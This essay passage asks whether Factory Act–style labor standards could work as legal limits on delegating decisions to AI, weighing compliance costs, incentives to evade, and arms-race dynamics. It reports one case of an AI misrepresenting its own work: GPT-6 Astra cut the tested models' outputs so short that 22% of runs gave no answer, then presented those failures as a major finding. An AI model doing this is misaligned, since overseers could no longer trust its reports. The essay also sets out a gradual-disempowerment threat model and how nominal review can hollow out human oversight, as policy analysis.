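# Where the labor standards analogy breaks down for limiting delegation to AI

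## Labor standards, delegation to AI and the case for comparing them

A labor standard is a legal minimum for working conditions that binds all competing employers. If the law forbids every bakery in a town from putting fourteen-year-olds on the night shift, no baker can undercut the others by doing it, and a baker who dislikes the practice loses nothing by avoiding it. Governments have written such rules since the early nineteenth century, at first for children in textile mills and later for most paid work.

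Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make a decision that a person would otherwise make. A bank delegates when its software refuses a loan that a loan officer would once have assessed. It also delegates when the officer still signs the refusal but has stopped reading the file, because the software is then making the decision. A delegation limit is a rule that reserves certain decisions for people, or requires a person to review them, even where AI would be faster or better. For example, a law could require a loan officer to examine every refusal before the letter goes out.

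A limit on delegation to AI matters when an organization would gain by ignoring it. A bank does not need a law to keep it from using software that loses it money, but it may need one when the software is profitable. Limits on the working day are similar in this respect, so some people hope that rules modeled on factory law could stop firms and states from handing more and more decisions to AI just because their rivals do.

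### The British Factory Acts

The usual historical example is the series of British laws that limited the hours and ages of factory workers. The act of 1802 limited apprentices in textile mills to twelve hours a day and banned them from night work. The act of 1833 barred textile mills other than silk mills from employing children under nine, limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week and those aged thirteen to seventeen to twelve hours a day, and set up a factory inspectorate. In 1844 Parliament extended the twelve-hour limit to women, and in 1847 it cut the limit to ten hours for women and for everyone under eighteen. Some mills then split shifts to spread those ten hours over a much longer day. The act of 1850 ended this by fixing the hours between which women and young people could work, normally 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., but it also raised the daily limit to ten and a half hours. The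 act of 1874 restored the ten-hour day in textile factories and began to raise the minimum age to ten.

None of these acts limited the hours of adult men. Many mill workers still expected them to limit men's hours in practice, because men made up at most a quarter of the factory workforce in 1835 and a mill could hardly run without the other workers.

### Two mills and a penalty

A mill owner who thought twelve hours too long for a child could stop at ten, but competing mills would have kept to twelve. John Cam Hobhouse, an MP who sponsored several factory bills, told the House of Commons in 1831 that the leading manufacturers wanted Parliament to end night work in small mills, because large mills that obeyed the law could not compete with them. He overstated their support (his bill covered all textile mills, and Parliament cut it back to cotton), but the complaint makes sense, and a small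 game shows why.

Suppose two mills sell the same yarn, and each owner either keeps to a ten-hour day or runs the mill longer. If both keep to ten hours, each earns a profit of 8, in arbitrary units. If both run longer, the extra yarn pushes the price down and each earns 6. If only one keeps to ten hours, that owner loses customers and earns 2, while the other earns 10.

| An owner's profit | Rival restrains | Rival runs long hours |
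|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 8 | 2 |
| Run long hours, no law | 10 | 6 |
| Run long hours, with a law | 10 − p × F | 6 − p × F |

Without a law, each owner earns more by running long hours whatever the rival does. If the rival keeps shorter hours, the owner earns 10 instead of 8, and if the rival runs long hours, 6 instead of 2. So both run long hours and earn 6, although each would earn 8 if both kept shorter hours.

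A law limiting hours changes these payoffs. If p is the chance that the authorities detect a breach and F is the penalty, a violator expects to lose p × F. Against a rival who restrains, long hours now bring in 10 − p × F, which is less than 8 once the expected penalty exceeds 2. Against a rival who also breaks the law, they bring in 6 − p × F, which is less than 2 only once the expected penalty exceeds 4. An expected penalty above 4 therefore makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. Between 2 and 4, owners obey if they expect their rivals to obey and cheat if they expect them to cheat, so a fairly weak law can work in a trade that already respects it but fail in one that does not.

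The gain from breaking the rule, G for short, is what a firm or state earns by ignoring a limit that its rivals obey. Here it is 10 − 8 = 2. The enforcement condition says that a limit holds when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds that gain:

p × F > G

When the condition is met, nobody has a reason to be the first to break a rule that the others keep. Getting a lawless trade to start obeying may take more, so the safe figure in this example is 4 rather than 2. A low F can break the condition as easily as a low p. Factory inspectors reported in the 1830s that magistrates cut fines so much that it paid to break the law and settle the occasional penalty.

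If the lone violator earns 30 instead of 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint is the better choice against a restrained rival only if 30 − p × F is less than 8, so the expected penalty has to exceed 22. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine has to rise from just over 40 to just over 220. If the fine cannot go above 50, perhaps because the mill would go bankrupt and pay nothing, the chance of detection has to rise from 8% to 44%. With an expected penalty of 10, which was more than enough before, each owner now does better by breaking the law if the other obeys it, and by obeying it if the other breaks it. The stable outcome is that one mill obeys the law while the other profits from breaking it.

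The change also affects who would want the law. If a lone violator earns 10, the two owners together earn 16 when both show restraint and 12 when one cheats, so they have a shared reason to ask Parliament for a limit, much as Hobhouse said the large manufacturers did. If a lone violator earns 30, they together earn 32 when one cheats, so they would do better to let one mill run all night and split the proceeds. Any demand for a limit would then have to come from people whose losses do not appear in the table.

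### Why competition might push people out of decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that AI poses a problem of this kind. Its title refers to people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without any sudden takeover.

The argument starts with two reasons large institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to function. Firms need workers, whose wages return to firms as consumer demand, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than we notice, because we have never seen an economy or a state without it. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply would remove the dependence. It would also weaken deliberate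 steering, since a strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers.

Competition gives companies and states a motive to delegate to AI. As AI systems make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and the allocation of resources, companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those willing to cede control, and may go under. States face similar pressure from one another in defense, economic planning and diplomacy. Kulveit and colleagues also point to scale. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, while a firm can replicate an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it around the clock. These are reasons to expect a G closer to 22 than to 2, but the argument is conceptual and they don't quantify it.

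All of this can happen even when AI systems do what they are told. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or operator wants, and much AI safety research aims to achieve this. A perfectly intent-aligned lending system does what the bank wants, which depends on what the bank's competitors are doing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies can drift away from human interests while each AI system faithfully follows the goals it was given. The analogy with the mills is close here, because a spinning machine that worked perfectly did nothing to shorten the working day.

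Two further points in the paper make the problem harder than it is in the game. Employing a person brings minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while running an AI system brought few comparable costs when the paper was written in early 2025. Existing labor standards therefore increase the gain from delegation by raising the cost of employing the person whom the software would replace. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a scenario from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because they can close deals faster. A firm that keeps people in charge then loses trading partners as well as its ability to compete on cost. In the game, this would lower the lone restrainer's payoff. If that payoff fell from 2 to 0, the expected penalty needed to make restraint safe in the original example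 would rise from 4 to 6.

Kulveit and colleagues consider limiting delegation through rules that mandate human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI autonomy in particular domains, along with other remedies such as taxes on AI revenues and cultural norms in favor of human agency. They conclude that limits on AI influence will probably serve as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones. Such rules often sacrifice value, and the more value they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them, whatever the spirit or letter of the law. In terms of the enforcement condition, p × F has to grow as G grows. A limit also loses much of its force if only some countries adopt it, since the strongest economies may then be the ones whose people have the least influence.

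They also reject the two-mill game's assumption that the law stands outside the competition. Companies that profit from replacing people will use some of that profit to influence governments and public opinion, and if they succeed, they will profit more. Victorian mill owners lobbied too, but they still needed their workers, and on this account the owners of an automated firm would not.

### Whether joint restraint is worth having

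The comparison assumes that firms do better when all of them restrain than when none do. This holds in the game, where each owner gets 8 if both restrain and 6 if neither does, but it may be false for AI. If the systems are well aligned and decide better than people do, universal delegation could leave every firm richer and every customer better served. If universal delegation were worth 12 to each firm instead of 6, the firms would have no dilemma to escape, and a delegation limit would only make them poorer. People are also often biased, tired or badly informed, so a rule that keeps them in charge of loans or medical treatment could harm the people it is supposed to protect.

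Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. In the milder of their two scenarios for the economy, people keep their wealth and may even prosper through capital ownership or public transfers, but they have less and less say in economic decisions. Growth figures look excellent throughout, yet people lose the ability to change course later, and this loss does not show up in any firm's accounts.

The factory comparison still holds despite the objection, but in a changed form. A child's ruined health did not show up in the mill owner's accounts either, and Parliament did not pass the Factory Acts mainly to raise mill profits. But anyone could see the purpose of a ten-hour day, whereas a delegation limit gives up a better decision now to preserve influence that people may need one day. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends a great deal on how far one trusts the systems to stay aligned, and people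 who are confident of that have little reason to want the limit.

### Could the competitors simply agree?

Suppose that joint restraint is worth having. A common reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that coordinating on it should not be too hard. Governments can regulate companies, and few parties have to agree because only a small number of companies and states lead in AI. If intent alignment succeeds, their leaders will have truthful and very capable AI advisers that can warn them when they are about to lose control and help them negotiate. On this view, it would be strange for a few dozen powerful people to knowingly compete until they lost their power. The process is also gradual, which leaves time to react.

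Repetition is a further ground for optimism, because rivals who meet again and again can punish one another without a court. Take the two mills, with no law, and suppose that each owner restrains for as long as the other does, and that a single breach ends the restraint for good. Let d be the weight that an owner gives to the next round relative to the present one. Restraint pays if

8 / (1 − d) ≥ 10 + 6d / (1 − d)

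which works out to d ≥ 1/2. An owner who cares at least half as much about next year as about this year will keep the bargain. With a lone violator's payoff of 30, the same calculation gives d ≥ 11/12, so next year has to count for about 92% of this year. The informal route to restraint thus depends on G just as the legal one does. It fails altogether if one breach wins so much that there is no next round.

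In a later reply to readers, one of the paper's authors doubted that even fully aligned AI representatives for everyone would solve the important collective action problems (cases like the two mills, where each party's best move leaves all of them worse off). The author was not certain, and framed the disagreement as a factual question about whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might find a settlement. They might also rush to commit to threats before the others could, and a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated bargain for fear of being outwitted.

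Verification is also a practical difficulty. Before trusting a promise made by another country's AI, a state would want to inspect how that country trained it, but the other country may refuse because the inspection would reveal its secrets. Smarter advisers would not obviously solve this problem.

The reply seems strongest for the few organizations that build the most advanced systems. It is weaker for delegation itself, which happens in every bank, hospital and ministry that uses those systems. An agreement among five developers would determine which AI systems are available, but not whether a loan officer using one still reads the file.

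Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, focuses on AI developers. He agrees that many of the risks remain even if advanced AI reliably does what people want, but he is more hopeful about limits. He argues that governments have already restricted nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction and the bioengineering of humans. He proposes legal caps on the computation used to train and run AI, and he thinks states could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. He says the plan still lacks the political and social will it needs. However, his precedents are bans on a few exceptional dangers, and the caps would restrict how powerful AI becomes, not which everyday decisions people hand to it. A limit on delegation would have to be more like labor standards, which set a minimum for ordinary business in thousands of workplaces.

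### The labor question again

The best-known recent attempt to connect AI with the history of labor comes from the Catholic Church. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, addresses the safeguarding of the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In that 1891 letter, Leo XIII discussed the condition of industrial workers, defended their right to form associations and asked the state to protect them from excessive hours. By choosing the anniversary, Leo XIV placed AI in the same line of teaching.

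Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, said the encyclical "could have been a document written by the trade union movement" (O'Connell, 2026, *AFL-CIO president*). Her welcome is some evidence that limits on AI could find the kind of allies that factory reform had, but not that the limits would work. Unions are also likely to care most about jobs and working conditions, which overlap only partly with whether people or AI make decisions. For example, a bank could keep all its loan officers employed and still let software decide every loan.

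Whether factory law is a good guide to limits on delegation to AI depends on four features of the older system. First, the gain from breaking the rule has to be small enough for a realistic penalty to outweigh it. Second, the rule needs supporters who can make a legislature pass it and keep the penalties from weakening afterwards. Third, outsiders have to be able to tell a breach from compliance, because otherwise the expected penalty, p × F, is zero. Fourth, a society that is growing richer may find it easier to give up some output for the sake of a limit, provided that the output lost does not grow just as fast.

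## The cost of compliance: shorter hours and slower decisions

Mill owners in the 1830s expected a shorter day to do more than trim their profit margins, and the best-known economist to take up their case thought it would wipe them out. Yet people who doubt the comparison between factory law and limits on delegation to AI often begin by arguing that labor standards only trimmed a mill's margins, whereas a limit on delegation would give up much of what makes AI worth using. If they are right, the gain from breaking a delegation limit may be too large for any realistic penalty to outweigh.

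### Senior's last hour

Nassau Senior, the professor of political economy at Oxford, toured the cotton districts in 1837 and wrote to the President of the Board of Trade about proposals for a ten-hour day. In *Letters on the Factory Act*, he argued that a cotton mill earned all its net profit in the last hour of work.

Mills then ran for an average of eleven and a half hours a day (twelve on weekdays and nine on Saturday), which Senior divided into 23 half-hours. He imagined an owner who had put £80,000 into the building and machinery and £20,000 into materials and wages. The owner recovers the £20,000 by selling the goods and spends it again about every two months, so he spends about £100,000 a year. Yearly sales are £115,000, or £5,000 for each half-hour of the day. By Senior's reckoning, the first twenty half-hours pay back the £100,000, the next covers £5,000 of wear on the mill and machinery,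 and the last two yield the net profit of £10,000. If Parliament shortened the day by an hour, the profit would vanish, and if it shortened the day by an hour and a half, to ten hours, the owner could not afford to replace worn machines either.

Senior mistakenly let sales fall with the hours but held costs constant. A mill that runs for less time uses less cotton and coal, and if it pays by the hour, it also pays less in wages. DeLong (2018), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, calls the error a blunder and traces it to Senior's failure to see that shorter hours also require less working capital. The table applies the correction to Senior's figures.

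| Yearly figures | 11.5-hour day | 10-hour day, Senior's reckoning | 10-hour day, costs fall with hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Materials and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £86,957 |
| Wear on mill and machinery | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | −£5,000 | £8,043 |

Senior partly noticed the problem when he considered lengthening the working day. For a thirteen-hour day he added £2,600 to the owner's working capital, which is the right proportion, but he counted that sum only once, although the owner would spend it about five times a year. He concluded that the longer day would more than double the profit. With the full cost included, it would raise the profit by about a fifth.

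Even after the correction, a ten-hour day costs the owner about a fifth of the profit, and this assumes that workers accept less pay for the shorter day, which many hoped to avoid. Senior did not separate wages from materials, but if wages made up £30,000 of the £100,000 and the owner kept paying them in full, the profit would fall to about £4,100, a loss of nearly three-fifths. The claim that labor standards only trimmed costs therefore understates the loss. With the same machines and the same pace of work, the ten-hour day would have been expensive, though far from ruinous. A 15% rise in output per hour would have made up the loss.

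Senior also had a better argument, which still holds after the correction. A mill owner pays for machinery whether or not it is running. Edmund Ashworth, a manufacturer, told him that a laborer who puts down a spade leaves eighteen pence of capital idle, while a mill worker who goes home leaves £100 idle. Senior expected fixed capital to grow from four times working capital to six, seven or even ten times within a few years, and he thought this would give owners a stronger motive for long hours.

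### What happened to output and wages

Going from twelve hours to ten cuts output by at most a sixth if each remaining hour yields at least as much as before. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 cut the mill week from 69 hours to 58, or by 16%. Many owners evaded it, and the compromise of 1850 set the week at about 60 hours, 13% below the original 69.

The relevant years therefore start in 1850. Jeans's *Factory Act Legislation*, the Cobden Prize essay for 1891, dates effective regulation from then. The late 1840s are also a poor guide because trade was slack after 1844, and many owners, unable to sell their goods, ran short hours anyway.

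Opponents of the acts predicted that output, wages and profits would fall, costs and prices would rise, and foreign trade would be lost. Sir James Graham, the home secretary, told the Commons in 1844 that wages would have to fall by about 23%, a seventh for the lost labor and a twelfth to compensate owners for idle machinery. Senior passed on an estimate from the fine spinners that prices would rise by 16%. The industry exported three-quarters of its production, and he feared for that trade because foreign mills ran thirteen to sixteen hours a day.

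Very little of this came true. According to figures quoted in Parliament in 1874, cotton exports rose from roughly 1,000 million yards in 1850 to 2,000 million in 1860 and 3,000 million in 1870. The number of mills in Lancashire grew by 4% between 1839 and 1850, by 19% between 1850 and 1856, and by 33% between 1856 and 1862. A factory inspector reported in 1859 that no branch of textile work paid less than it had in 1833, and that wages had risen by 12% on average.

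An industry can grow quickly under a law and still be smaller than it would have been without it, as Jeans recognizes. She gives most of the credit for the boom to free trade, which opened foreign markets to British cloth in the same years. Machines were also improving fast. In 1841 a spinner with three assistants minded 300 to 400 spindles. Thirty years later a spinner with five assistants minded 2,200 and produced seven times as much yarn. Output per worker had therefore grown nearly fivefold, which far outweighed the loss of a sixth of the working day.

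Jeans argues that the law itself hastened this change, because owners who could no longer lengthen the day had to get more out of each hour. Inspectors agreed, and one wrote in 1858 that mills made at least as much in the shorter day as they had in the longer one. Inspectors had some interest in finding that the law they enforced did no harm, but Leonard Horner is more persuasive than most because he had publicly predicted harm. In 1837, as inspector for the Manchester district, he agreed with Senior that a ten-hour day would have fatal consequences. In 1844 he still believed that owners could hardly run their machines any faster. By 1859 he reported that many of those owners thought the acts had done a great deal of good without harming their trade.

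Rest also helped, although the evidence is thinner. Lord Shaftesbury, who led the campaign for shorter hours, collected letters from owners who had cut the day voluntarily. One was puzzled that his men produced as much in eleven hours as in twelve, until a spinner told him that they slept better and the afternoons no longer dragged. That requires 9% more output per hour, which seems believable for workers who had been exhausted. But a campaigner chose these letters, and the owners who tried shorter hours were probably the ones who expected them to work.

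Workers bore part of the burden. A witness speaking for delegates from sixteen textile districts said in 1863 that workers now had to do twelve hours' work in less than ten, with one person minding three or four looms where a person with two helpers had once minded two. Some people also lost their jobs because of the acts, particularly the very young, the old and the sick, whom owners stopped hiring once they needed a faster pace. The cost of shorter hours was real but much smaller than forecast, and owners recovered a good deal of it by changing how the work was done.

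### A fixed share and a fixed delay

A limit on working hours reduces output by the same proportion no matter how good the machines become. A mill that runs for ten hours instead of twelve loses a sixth of its potential output, whether its looms are slow or fast. A rival that breaks the law and runs for twelve hours makes 20% more than a compliant mill with the same equipment, and that advantage stays at 20% if both mills double the speed of their looms.

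A required human decision works differently because the time it takes does not shrink when the machines around it improve. Suppose a bank needs 100 hours to handle a large business loan, from the first documents to the signed contract, and 5 of those hours go to a loan officer who studies the file and decides. If AI speeds up the other 95 hours by a factor of s, a bank that keeps the officer needs 95/s + 5 hours, while a rival that also automates the decision needs 100/s.

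| AI speed-up (s) | Hours with a human decision | Hours without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 10 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 1 | 5.95 |
| 1,000 | 5.095 | 0.1 | about 51 |

At the start, the officer accounts for a twentieth of the work, and the bank takes no longer than its rival. After a tenfold speed-up the bank takes 45% longer than the rival, and after a hundredfold speed-up it takes almost six times as long. However fast the software becomes, the bank still needs at least five hours. The same happens in computing, where the part of a program that engineers cannot speed up ends up determining how long the whole program takes.

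The most important difference in cost between the two kinds of rule is that faster machines helped mills absorb the ten-hour day, but they make a rule requiring a human decision more expensive to obey.

### When the delay does not matter

The example assumes that the human step holds up the rest of the work, which often isn't the case. If the bank has a thousand independent loan files, it can hire more officers to work in parallel. Each file still waits five hours, but the bank finishes as many files per day as its rival. Mill owners had a similar option in theory. Jeans calculates that an owner would have needed six workers in place of every five to maintain output with the same machines.

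Parallel review removes the bottleneck, but the bank still has to pay its officers. At $40 an hour, five hours of human labor add $200 to the cost of each file, and that amount stays the same while the cost of the automated work falls toward zero. Parallel review also does little for work in which each decision depends on the one before, such as a negotiation, or for a contest that the fastest bidder wins. Combat is the extreme case. Many business loan customers, though, would hardly notice whether the answer took one hour or six, and the bank would lose little by being slower.

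Sampling is cheaper still. Suppose the officer examines only a fraction f of the files and the software decides the rest. The average handling time, compared with full automation, is then

1 + 0.05 × f × (s − 1)

If AI speeds up the work a hundredfold, a bank that has people check one file in twenty takes about 25% longer than its fully automated rival, compared with 495% longer if they check every file. But if AI gets another ten times faster, checking one file in twenty makes the bank take three and a half times as long as the rival. To keep the delay at 25%, the bank has to cut its sample to about one file in two hundred. So as AI gets faster, people have to check an ever smaller share of decisions to keep the delay small, unless they can do the checks alongside the work or after it.

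Sampling also changes what the rule achieves. An inspector who checks one file in two hundred may discover that the software treats some borrowers unfairly, which is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't ensure that a person decided any particular borrower's application. If lawmakers want a person to decide every application, sampling is not enough, and they have to accept the higher cost.

Review can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the software gets 90 of 100 decisions right and the officer overturns 12 of them, 4 correctly and 8 wrongly. The bank now gets 86 right and has also paid for the officer's time. A reviewer improves the results only if they are right more often than wrong when they disagree with the software, and this becomes harder as the software improves.

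### Are the gains available yet?

All of this assumes that the software can do the work without a person, and in many office jobs it still can't. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

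A manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work, so that score does not mean that the models did 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was testing to such short outputs that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. A person who knew the field would probably have caught the mistake in minutes, but a firm that had removed that person would have published the finding.

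The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered newer models. It found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

Epoch is a small organization with demanding standards, so its results may not carry over to routine work such as processing invoices. But they suggest why a delegation limit might cost many firms nothing today. Suppose a human review costs $200 and catches every error, and each missed error costs the firm $2,000. If the software errs in 20% of cases, skipping the review saves $200 but costs $400 on average, so the firm would keep the reviewer even without a law. At an error rate of 10%, the two sums are equal. At 1%, skipping the review saves $200 and costs only $20 on average. As the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the firm's average gain from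 breaking the same rule rises from −$200 to $180 per case.

The turning point comes earlier when someone else suffers from the errors. A bank that refuses a good borrower loses a little interest, but the borrower may lose a business. If an error costs the bank only $500, it will want to drop the review as soon as the error rate falls below 40%. A law would matter most in cases like this, and the bank would start wanting to break it while the software was still quite bad.

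For some tasks, checking a model's work has already stopped being worthwhile. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The researchers expect other tasks to follow one by one as models improve. An early test could therefore badly underestimate the burden of a limit on delegation. A legislature might pass a rule when it imposes no burden and find a few years later that most of the industry wants it repealed.

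How soon this happens depends on the pace of AI progress, which is fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also cites a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In a later METR post on its tests of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

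These findings don't contradict Epoch's, because a model that can work through a long task may still make mistakes that someone has to catch. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that AI systems can attempt more and more of a skilled person's work but cannot yet finish much of it unsupervised. For much office work, then, the claim that delegation limits give up central productivity gains is still a forecast, though a plausible one. Firms that believe it have reason to oppose limits before the gains arrive.

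### The incentive to get around a limit

The loan example illustrates the warning from Kulveit and colleagues that costlier limits invite more evasion. Suppose a bank handles large loans one after another for 1,000 hours and can find customers for all of them on the same terms. With a tenfold speed-up, it completes 69 loans if an officer decides and 100 if software does. With a hundredfold speed-up, it completes 168 loans with an officer and 1,000 with software. When AI becomes ten times faster, the gain from ignoring the rule therefore grows about 27 times, from 31 loans to 832.

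A limit holds only while the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it, so regulators would have to raise the expected penalty 27-fold to keep the same deterrent. A mill whose looms became ten times faster would gain only ten times more by cheating, and its lead over an honest competitor would stay at 20%. The loan figures overstate the problem in one respect, because a bank that made so many extra loans would soon have to accept lower rates or weaker borrowers. But they also leave out the best customers that a bank needing six hours to answer may lose to a rival that answers in one.

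The easiest way around the rule is to keep the officer but cut the time spent on each file. If the officer spends five minutes on each file instead of five hours, the hundredfold-faster bank needs about 1.03 hours per loan, compared with 1 hour for the bank that has no officer. This recovers more than 99% of the time the bank would save by openly breaking the law, and a human still signs every contract. This is nominal review, in which a human approves the decision on paper but the machine's output determines it. A mill owner could not evade a ten-hour limit as easily, because at least the workers could tell when they had worked twelve hours.

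Kulveit and colleagues describe another process that would make compliance more burdensome over time. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, even before the software is ready. If banks stop training loan officers, experienced ones become scarce, and the remaining reviewers are slower, more expensive or less able to find mistakes, so the rule also protects less. Requiring banks to keep training people might slow this down, but someone would have to pay for the training.

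The argument has a gap, because firms with an incentive to evade a rule may still obey it. Most firms obey many laws that they could profitably break, out of habit, conscience or fear for their reputation. These motives come under more pressure as the gain from breaking a rule grows, but we can't tell from that when they will fail. The argument still counts heavily against a limit whose penalties a legislature sets once and never updates.

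### Forecasts of ruin and how firms adapt

The usual reply is that industries always predict disaster and then cope, and the Factory Acts are a good example. Jeans finds the same predictions in the debates of 1833, 1844, 1874 and 1878, and notes that an elderly member of Parliament said in 1874 that he had heard them all during the debates on the Ten Hours Bill.

Senior's pamphlet illustrates how such forecasts go wrong. His figures came from the manufacturers, who opposed the law, and he admitted that scarcely any of them could say accurately what profit they were making. They told him 10% a year including interest, but Horner thought the true figure might be 15%. More importantly, Senior assumed that the machines and the pace of work would stay the same. Firms know what a rule would cost them if they changed nothing, but they usually don't yet know what they will change.

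The same could well be true of delegation limits. A bank that must keep its loan officer has a strong incentive to use the officer's five hours well. Software could arrange the file, check the arithmetic and mark the two or three points the decision depends on. If this let the officer reach an equally careful judgment in one hour, the hundredfold-faster bank would need 1.95 hours per loan instead of 5.95. A forecast based on today's five hours would have greatly overestimated how much the limit slows lending.

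But firms cannot simply adapt as the mills did. Parliament wanted workers, above all children, to have time away from the machines, and faster looms did not take that time back, even if they made the remaining hours more tiring. A delegation limit exists to preserve a person's judgment, and the obvious way for a firm to save money is to use less of that judgment. When software marks the two or three important points in a file, the officer no longer chooses what is important. Compliance gets cheaper as the officer's work shrinks from reviewing a well-prepared file to giving a five-minute signature, but at some point along the way the officer stops making the decision. Low reported costs could therefore mean either that the industry had exaggerated, as the cotton masters did, or that firms were formally complying while their officers no longer exercised judgment.

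The Factory Acts are also only one case, which people remember because it turned out well. The case justifies some skepticism when an industry says a rule will destroy it. But we can't use it to decide how much to discount the industry's cost estimates for AI, because the technology's speed could make those estimates too low rather than too high.

### Limits on a few grave decisions

A rule need not cover every decision. Suppose the law required a full human decision for only one loan in a hundred, such as a loan that a whole town's employer depends on. After a hundredfold speed-up, the average handling time would be about 5% longer than under full automation. After a thousandfold speed-up, it would be 50% longer if every file had to wait its turn, and much less if the other ninety-nine could go ahead in the meantime. People also tend to be willing to wait for grave decisions, and few patients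 would object if a surgeon took an hour to decide whether to operate.

So narrow limits can be cheap, and they don't require people to be willing to bear large losses, as historians often say Britain was when it abolished the slave trade. But they leave out most of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues fear a gradual disempowerment that would come about mainly through ordinary decisions on hiring, buying, lending and investing, none of which looks grave by itself. A limit that covers 1% of decisions costs little because it allows the other 99% to go to AI. Supporters can reasonably answer that the 1% includes the decisions that would let people reverse course, such as whether to shut a system down or change the law that governs it. If legislators could identify those decisions in advance, a narrow rule might provide a good deal of protection for what it costs.

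AI developers have begun to try something similar on themselves. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the wait an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself. Like the loan officer's five hours, the wait puts a fixed delay into a process that AI is speeding up, but it is not strictly a delegation limit because human researchers do not have to approve anything during it.

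The direct delay from the 14-day wait is probably modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delay using a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. If developers kept up the wait throughout the period in which AI accelerates its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The second delay is longer, as one would expect if the wait applies again to each new model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

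Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it and 14 days is about 15%. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues, although he thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. Both assessments can be right, because a delay may use up much of a company's lead without slowing overall AI progress much.

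Investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public. A single day's share price proves little, and shareholders may have liked something else in the announcement. But the rise is consistent with the view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that restraint can bring benefits that offset part of what a company gives up. Amodei says that Anthropic recruited many people because of some responsible practice, asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down, and then saw those companies take more interest in the practice. A firm that attracts better staff or more trusting customers by obeying a limit has less to gain from breaking it. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account of his own company, and he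 grants that competition also pushes firms the other way.

He does not propose relying on goodwill for waits much longer than two weeks. He suggests a law that would bind all frontier developers to an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and give an agency the power to lengthen it substantially. Lifland, who supports the idea but thinks the wait should be longer, estimates that it would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of most white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A company that adopted such a wait alone could lose most of a lead of a few months with each new model, much like a mill owner who stopped at ten hours while a competitor ran for twelve.

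## Military competition and limits on delegation

A law like the one Amodei suggests could bind every AI developer in the United States, but not developers in China. American companies that obeyed it would keep pace with one another while foreign companies moved ahead, and Congress might then worry more about the country's security than about company profits.

Employers compete under a government that can punish any of them for breaking the rules, but two rival states have no such authority over them. A court may rule against one of them and other countries may impose sanctions, but nobody can reliably force a major power to keep a promise about its weapons. The penalty for a breach therefore comes mostly from the rival, as it did for the two mills when they had no law.

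That can be enough if the rival reacts quickly. Suppose two states agree to keep people in charge of their weapons. A state that cheats alone gains 5 units a month compared with mutual restraint. Once the other state has discovered the breach and caught up, both are worse off by 1 unit a month, because they are back in an arms race. If both governments look 60 months ahead and catching up takes T months, cheating pays when

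5 × T > 60 − T

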